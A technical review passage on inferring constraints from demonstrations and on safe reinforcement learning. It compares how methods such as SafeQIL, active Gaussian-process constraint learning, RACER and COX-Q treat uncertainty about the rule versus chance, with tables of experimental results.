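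A margin meant to cover ignorance should shrink as data accumulate. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) show that a learner that is risk-averse about the unknown parameters of its environment tends to underestimate how well a policy will do, and that this gap narrows with more data. The learner with the allowance of 12 needs a second margin for bad luck, which should depend on the slip rate and not on the number of trips it has studied.

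### Margins counted twice

A learner can also add the same margin twice. Suppose X lies at the centre of a 7-by-7 grid and the expert stays one cell clear of it because the floor is slippery. A learner that mistakes this margin for part of the constraint marks the eight neighbouring cells as forbidden. Because the learner can slip too, it then stays one cell clear of those cells. The expert avoids 9 of the 49 cells, and the learner avoids 25. If a second learner trained on the first one's trips and made the same mistake, it would have to avoid the whole grid.

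As with other constraints that are too broad, the only symptom is lost reward, which is easy to blame on a strict rule.

A learner can use one margin for ignorance and another for chance without double-counting. For example, it might plan on a low quantile of φ because it has seen few demonstrations, and limit the CVaR of its cost because it slips. But if the expert's slips, or its efforts to avoid them, also lower φ around X, the same slippery floor makes the learner cautious through both margins. To avoid this, the learner should account for the expert's slips when it infers the constraint, then add one margin based on its own slip rate, or no margin if it has perfect grip.

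### Doubt multiplied over steps

The original ICRL likelihood scores a trajectory by multiplying φ over its steps. If φ is 0.99 at every step, a 500-step trajectory scores 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

The product is correct if 0.99 describes independent chances. A traveller who has a 1% chance of slipping into a forbidden cell at each step will almost certainly do so within 500 steps. But if the 1% is doubt about a single rule that covers the whole area, the trajectory is 99% likely to be permitted, however long it is, and multiplying over 500 steps counts the same doubt 500 times. If the trajectory passes through five areas, each with its own rule, the probability is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

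The problem remains in ICRL's policy training, which adds up the learned costs, 1 − φ, instead of multiplying. The 500 steps have a total cost of 5, far above the near-zero budgets these methods use.

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to the product because a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look infeasible, which leads to overcautious behaviour. They add that the likelihood can also err in the other direction, since a trajectory with enough reward may look promising even if φ is only about 0.5 at some of its steps. Their method, SafeQIL, does not infer a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability φ(*s*) that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones, and the learner trains on a mixed reward:

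$$R(s,a)=\varphi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\varphi(s)\big)\log\varphi(s)$$

For a task reward of 1, this gives about 0.99 when φ is 0.99, 0.15 when φ is 0.5, and −4.5 when φ is 0.01. If φ stays at 0.99 for 500 steps, the learner loses only about 1% of its reward. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above a similar state in the demonstrations, so that a large predicted reward doesn't lead it away from the demonstrations.

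Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks in which a point robot or a car must avoid hazards. They steered with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred any cost, and trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives the average cost and reward per episode. Of the two settings for single-estimate ICRL, it includes only the one that had the lower cost in every task.

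| Task | Measure | No constraint | Single estimate | Variational ICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | Cost | 49 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| | Reward | 27.5 | −0.5 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Point robot, circle | Cost | 392 | 34 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| | Reward | 58.8 | 8.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Car, press buttons | Cost | 299 | 146 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| | Reward | 19.5 | −15.8 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
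| Car, push an object | Cost | 245 | 179 | 56 | 57 | 0 |
| | Reward | 1.5 | 1.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than single-estimate ICRL in all four tasks. Variational ICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three of them, but its reward collapsed in both car tasks, as we would expect if it overestimated uncertainty. In the goal task, however, its cost was higher than that of an agent trained with no constraint, so overestimated uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. SafeQIL also uses a different underlying training algorithm from the ICRL methods, which may account for some of the gap between them.

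SafeQIL doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Its classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own steps, so its output tends towards 0.5 in states that the expert and the learner visit equally often. The expert may have visited such a state many times, but SafeQIL would still halve the reward there and add a penalty.

The same authors repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, and most methods did not improve. SafeQIL's average cost went from 34 to 30, 34 and 44 in the goal task, and from 57 to 58, 100 and 77 in the pushing task. The authors suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so that similar situations came with conflicting actions. If they are right, treating the conflict as a shortage of data would lead to collecting more of the recordings that caused it. They suggest giving the policy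 a memory, which might let it identify the strategy in use and so account for some of the apparent randomness. The evidence for drift is indirect, though. The costs also vary a lot between seeds, and the methods were retuned for each amount of data.

### Asking where the doubt is

When the problem is ignorance of the rule, the natural response is to ask for the demonstration that would reduce it most. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* gives an algorithm for choosing that demonstration. It represents the constraint with a Gaussian process and repeats these steps:

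1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations press against the unknown limit, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Sample several plausible constraints from the posterior.
3. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the posterior variance is largest.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted route between them should press against that point.
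5. Ask the expert to travel between them, and add the result to the data.

On the doubtful route, an expert who walks straight across the cell shows that it is permitted, and one who goes around it gives strong evidence that it isn't.

The paper compares this with choosing starts and goals at random, measuring the share of sampled points that each method correctly classifies as permitted or forbidden. On three constraints for a simple wheeled robot, the active method scored 99.96%, 100% and 99.56%, and the random method scored 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92%. On a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, the active method misclassified 0.8% of points and the random method misclassified 5.8%.

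The variance in step 3 measures the learner's uncertainty about the constraint, so the learner would not request demonstrations on a slippery floor simply because outcomes there vary. But the method assumes deterministic dynamics and an expert whose route is at least locally optimal, and the simulations used an optimisation program as the expert. If a real expert slipped, the method could misjudge which points lie at the constraint's limit. The algorithm may also ask the expert to start somewhere forbidden, because it only requires each start and goal to be permitted with a chosen probability, which was 55% or 30% in the tests.

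Yue and colleagues study a learner that has to walk to a state before it can learn about it. In each state it visits, it sees where its own action leads and which action the expert would take, but never the cost. They prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated cost of a state-action pair is at most

$$\mathcal{C}(s,a)=\min\Big\{\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{\ell(s,a)}{2N(s,a)}},\;C_{\max}\Big\}$$

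where *N* is the number of visits, ℓ grows slowly with *N*, *C*_max is the largest possible cost, and σ depends on the task. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many visits. Their first strategy, BEAR, uses this bound as the reward for exploring, which sends the learner to places it has rarely visited. Their second, PCSE, does the same but considers only policies that might turn out to be optimal, because errors elsewhere don't affect the final behaviour.

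This bound shrinks with the number of visits even where transitions are random, so randomness alone cannot keep the learner returning to the same state indefinitely. In four grid worlds where a random action replaced the chosen one 5% of the time, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested, which included random exploration and maximum-entropy exploration. In two of the grids, the inferred constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route.

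The bound is too loose to use as an estimate of the error. With γ = 0.9, a 7-by-7 grid, eight actions, 95% confidence and a smallest reward advantage equal to a tenth of the maximum reward, it stays at *C*_max until the learner has tried each state-action pair about 300 million times. A learner that explores may also break the rule by entering a doubtful cell to find out what the expert would do there. PCSE limits this risk by capping how far the estimated cost can exceed the budget, and it lowers the cap as the estimates improve. On a physical robot, asking for a demonstration would usually be safer.

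### Caution when failures are visible

Other methods relax the learner's caution as it gains experience. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trains a small car to drive fast off-road with an ensemble of distributional critics. The critics predict reward instead of cost, and their disagreement again represents missing knowledge. The policy maximises the CVaR of their pooled predictions, so a single critic that predicts a crash can make it cautious. The car also begins with a low speed limit, which rises only while the critics' predictions for faster driving remain confident.

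On a real car one-tenth of full size, RACER had two failures during training, neither of them above 2 metres per second, and reached an average speed of 3.32 metres per second. A standard method had four failures, two of them above that speed, and reached 2.92. The simulations give a better idea of what each part contributes. These are the average numbers of failures during training, over five seeds:

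| Version | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 152 | 26 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

The second row provides the comparison missing from the UAICRL experiments, because that version still models chance. Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by about 40% on both kinds of ground, with no loss of speed. However, RACER's critics learn from every crash, because an episode that ends with the car upside down earns no further reward. Critics that all train on one learned cost get no such signal, so as their estimates converged, the learner would become less cautious without any new evidence about the rule.

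*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways during exploration. COX-Q also trains several distributional critics, but on a cost provided by the environment. For each quantile of future cost, it takes the critics' average and *subtracts* a multiple of their standard deviation. It then averages the highest of the resulting quantiles. The subtraction makes the learner optimistic about costs on which the critics disagree, while averaging the highest quantiles keeps it cautious about high costs that the critics agree could occur by chance.

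The two routes show the difference. Suppose there are ten critics with ten quantiles each. For a trip on the slippery route, every critic predicts nine quantiles of 0 and one of 1. On the doubtful route, one critic predicts 1 throughout and the other nine predict 0 throughout. If COX-Q subtracts one standard deviation, and we apply RACER's measure to costs, the results are:

| Estimate of cost for one trip | Slippery route | Doubtful route |
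|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RACER: worst 10% of the pooled predictions | 1 | 1 |
| COX-Q: optimistic quantiles, worst 10% | 1 | −0.2 |

Under RACER's measure, the learner is equally cautious about both routes, while under COX-Q it would try the doubtful one. If the learner can observe the cost, trying that route is reasonable, because one trip resolves the doubt with at most one violation. If the cost is hidden, the learner would take the risk and learn nothing, so the same optimism should lead it to ask the expert instead.

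COX-Q doesn't rely on optimism alone. Where the estimated cost is over budget, it looks for changes to the action that raise reward and lower cost together. It also shortens its exploratory steps so that the critics' *average* estimate of cost stays within the budget where possible. Li and colleagues compared it with a similar method that explores optimistically without these limits, on three simulated driving tasks with 2,000 test runs each:

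| Task | Unsafe events in training: without limits, COX-Q | Test collisions: without limits, COX-Q | Test timeouts: without limits, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215, 1,665 | 97, 99 | 887, 0 |
| Intersection | 3,589, 1,123 | 18, 12 | 12, 0 |
| T-junction | 3,837, 1,794 | 28, 21 | 86, 5 |

The limits cut unsafe events in training by roughly half or more and nearly eliminated timeouts, in which the car failed to reach its goal within a minute. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so small differences in collisions may be due to chance. Both methods explore optimistically, so the comparison is evidence for the limits but not for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the exploration strategy made little difference. Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the reliability of its epistemic estimate,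 because the critics train on one another's mixed predictions and may become too similar for their predictions to differ where they should.

### The case for a single risk measure

If the learner can't ask or explore, it may not need to distinguish the two kinds. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue this for offline learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. A crash is as bad whether it comes from bad luck or from ignorance, so they apply one risk measure to both. The policy then avoids situations unlike those in the dataset, where the learner is ignorant, as well as actions that could turn out badly by chance. Their algorithm was competitive on deterministic benchmarks and did better than existing methods on risk-sensitive objectives in stochastic environments. It is also simpler than combining a separate technique for each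 kind.

The argument is sound for a single trip on one of our two routes. Both routes have a 10% chance of a violation, and if no answer is available, knowing the source of the risk does not help the learner choose between them.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) argues for setting caution about the tail and caution about the model separately. Instead of a single estimated probability, its method keeps every probability that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. If a car has crossed a hazard repeatedly without a crash, the best estimate of the crash rate is zero. But if the method keeps every rate that makes the data at least 5% as likely as the best estimate does, the crash rate could still be up to 45% after five crossings and up to 6% after fifty. The learner then minimises CVaR under the worst of the probabilities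 it has kept.

One test used a driving task with a fixed dataset, in which a short route across three hazard cells leads to a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that minimised CVaR using only the best estimate took the short route as long as the data contained no crashes, because its estimate had no tail of bad outcomes to avoid. The agent that used a set of probabilities instead always took the safe detour and never crashed.

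This doesn't show that a learner needs two settings, because the losing agent ignored epistemic uncertainty. An agent with one risk measure over a full posterior, which is closer to what Rigter and colleagues propose, might have taken the detour too. The detour was also the right choice for a risk-averse driver however much data there was, so an agent could not do worse in this test by being too cautious.

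Over 100 trips, a single risk measure can still distinguish the two routes if the learner applies it to the total number of violations. The worst 10% of cases average 15.5 violations on the slippery route and 100 on the doubtful one, so a risk-averse learner that has to choose between them takes the slippery route. If it measures risk one trip at a time, the two routes again appear equally risky. *One Risk to Rule Them All* applies its measure step by step. It lists as future work measuring the risk of the whole outcome and using measures that allow a different aversion to each kind of uncertainty.

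Measuring the total is computationally harder. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies which risk measures over unknown transition probabilities work with ordinary step-by-step planning. For other measures, the planner may need to add information to the state, such as the cost so far, or nest one risk measure inside another.

Once the learner can ask questions, scoring the routes by risk is no longer enough. The risk score for a single trip doesn't show that asking about the doubtful route could save hundreds of steps, while asking about the slippery one would save none. A planner could still use one objective if it treated asking as another action and predicted how each possible answer would change its later trips. To make that prediction, it would need a posterior over the rules and a separate model of the slips.
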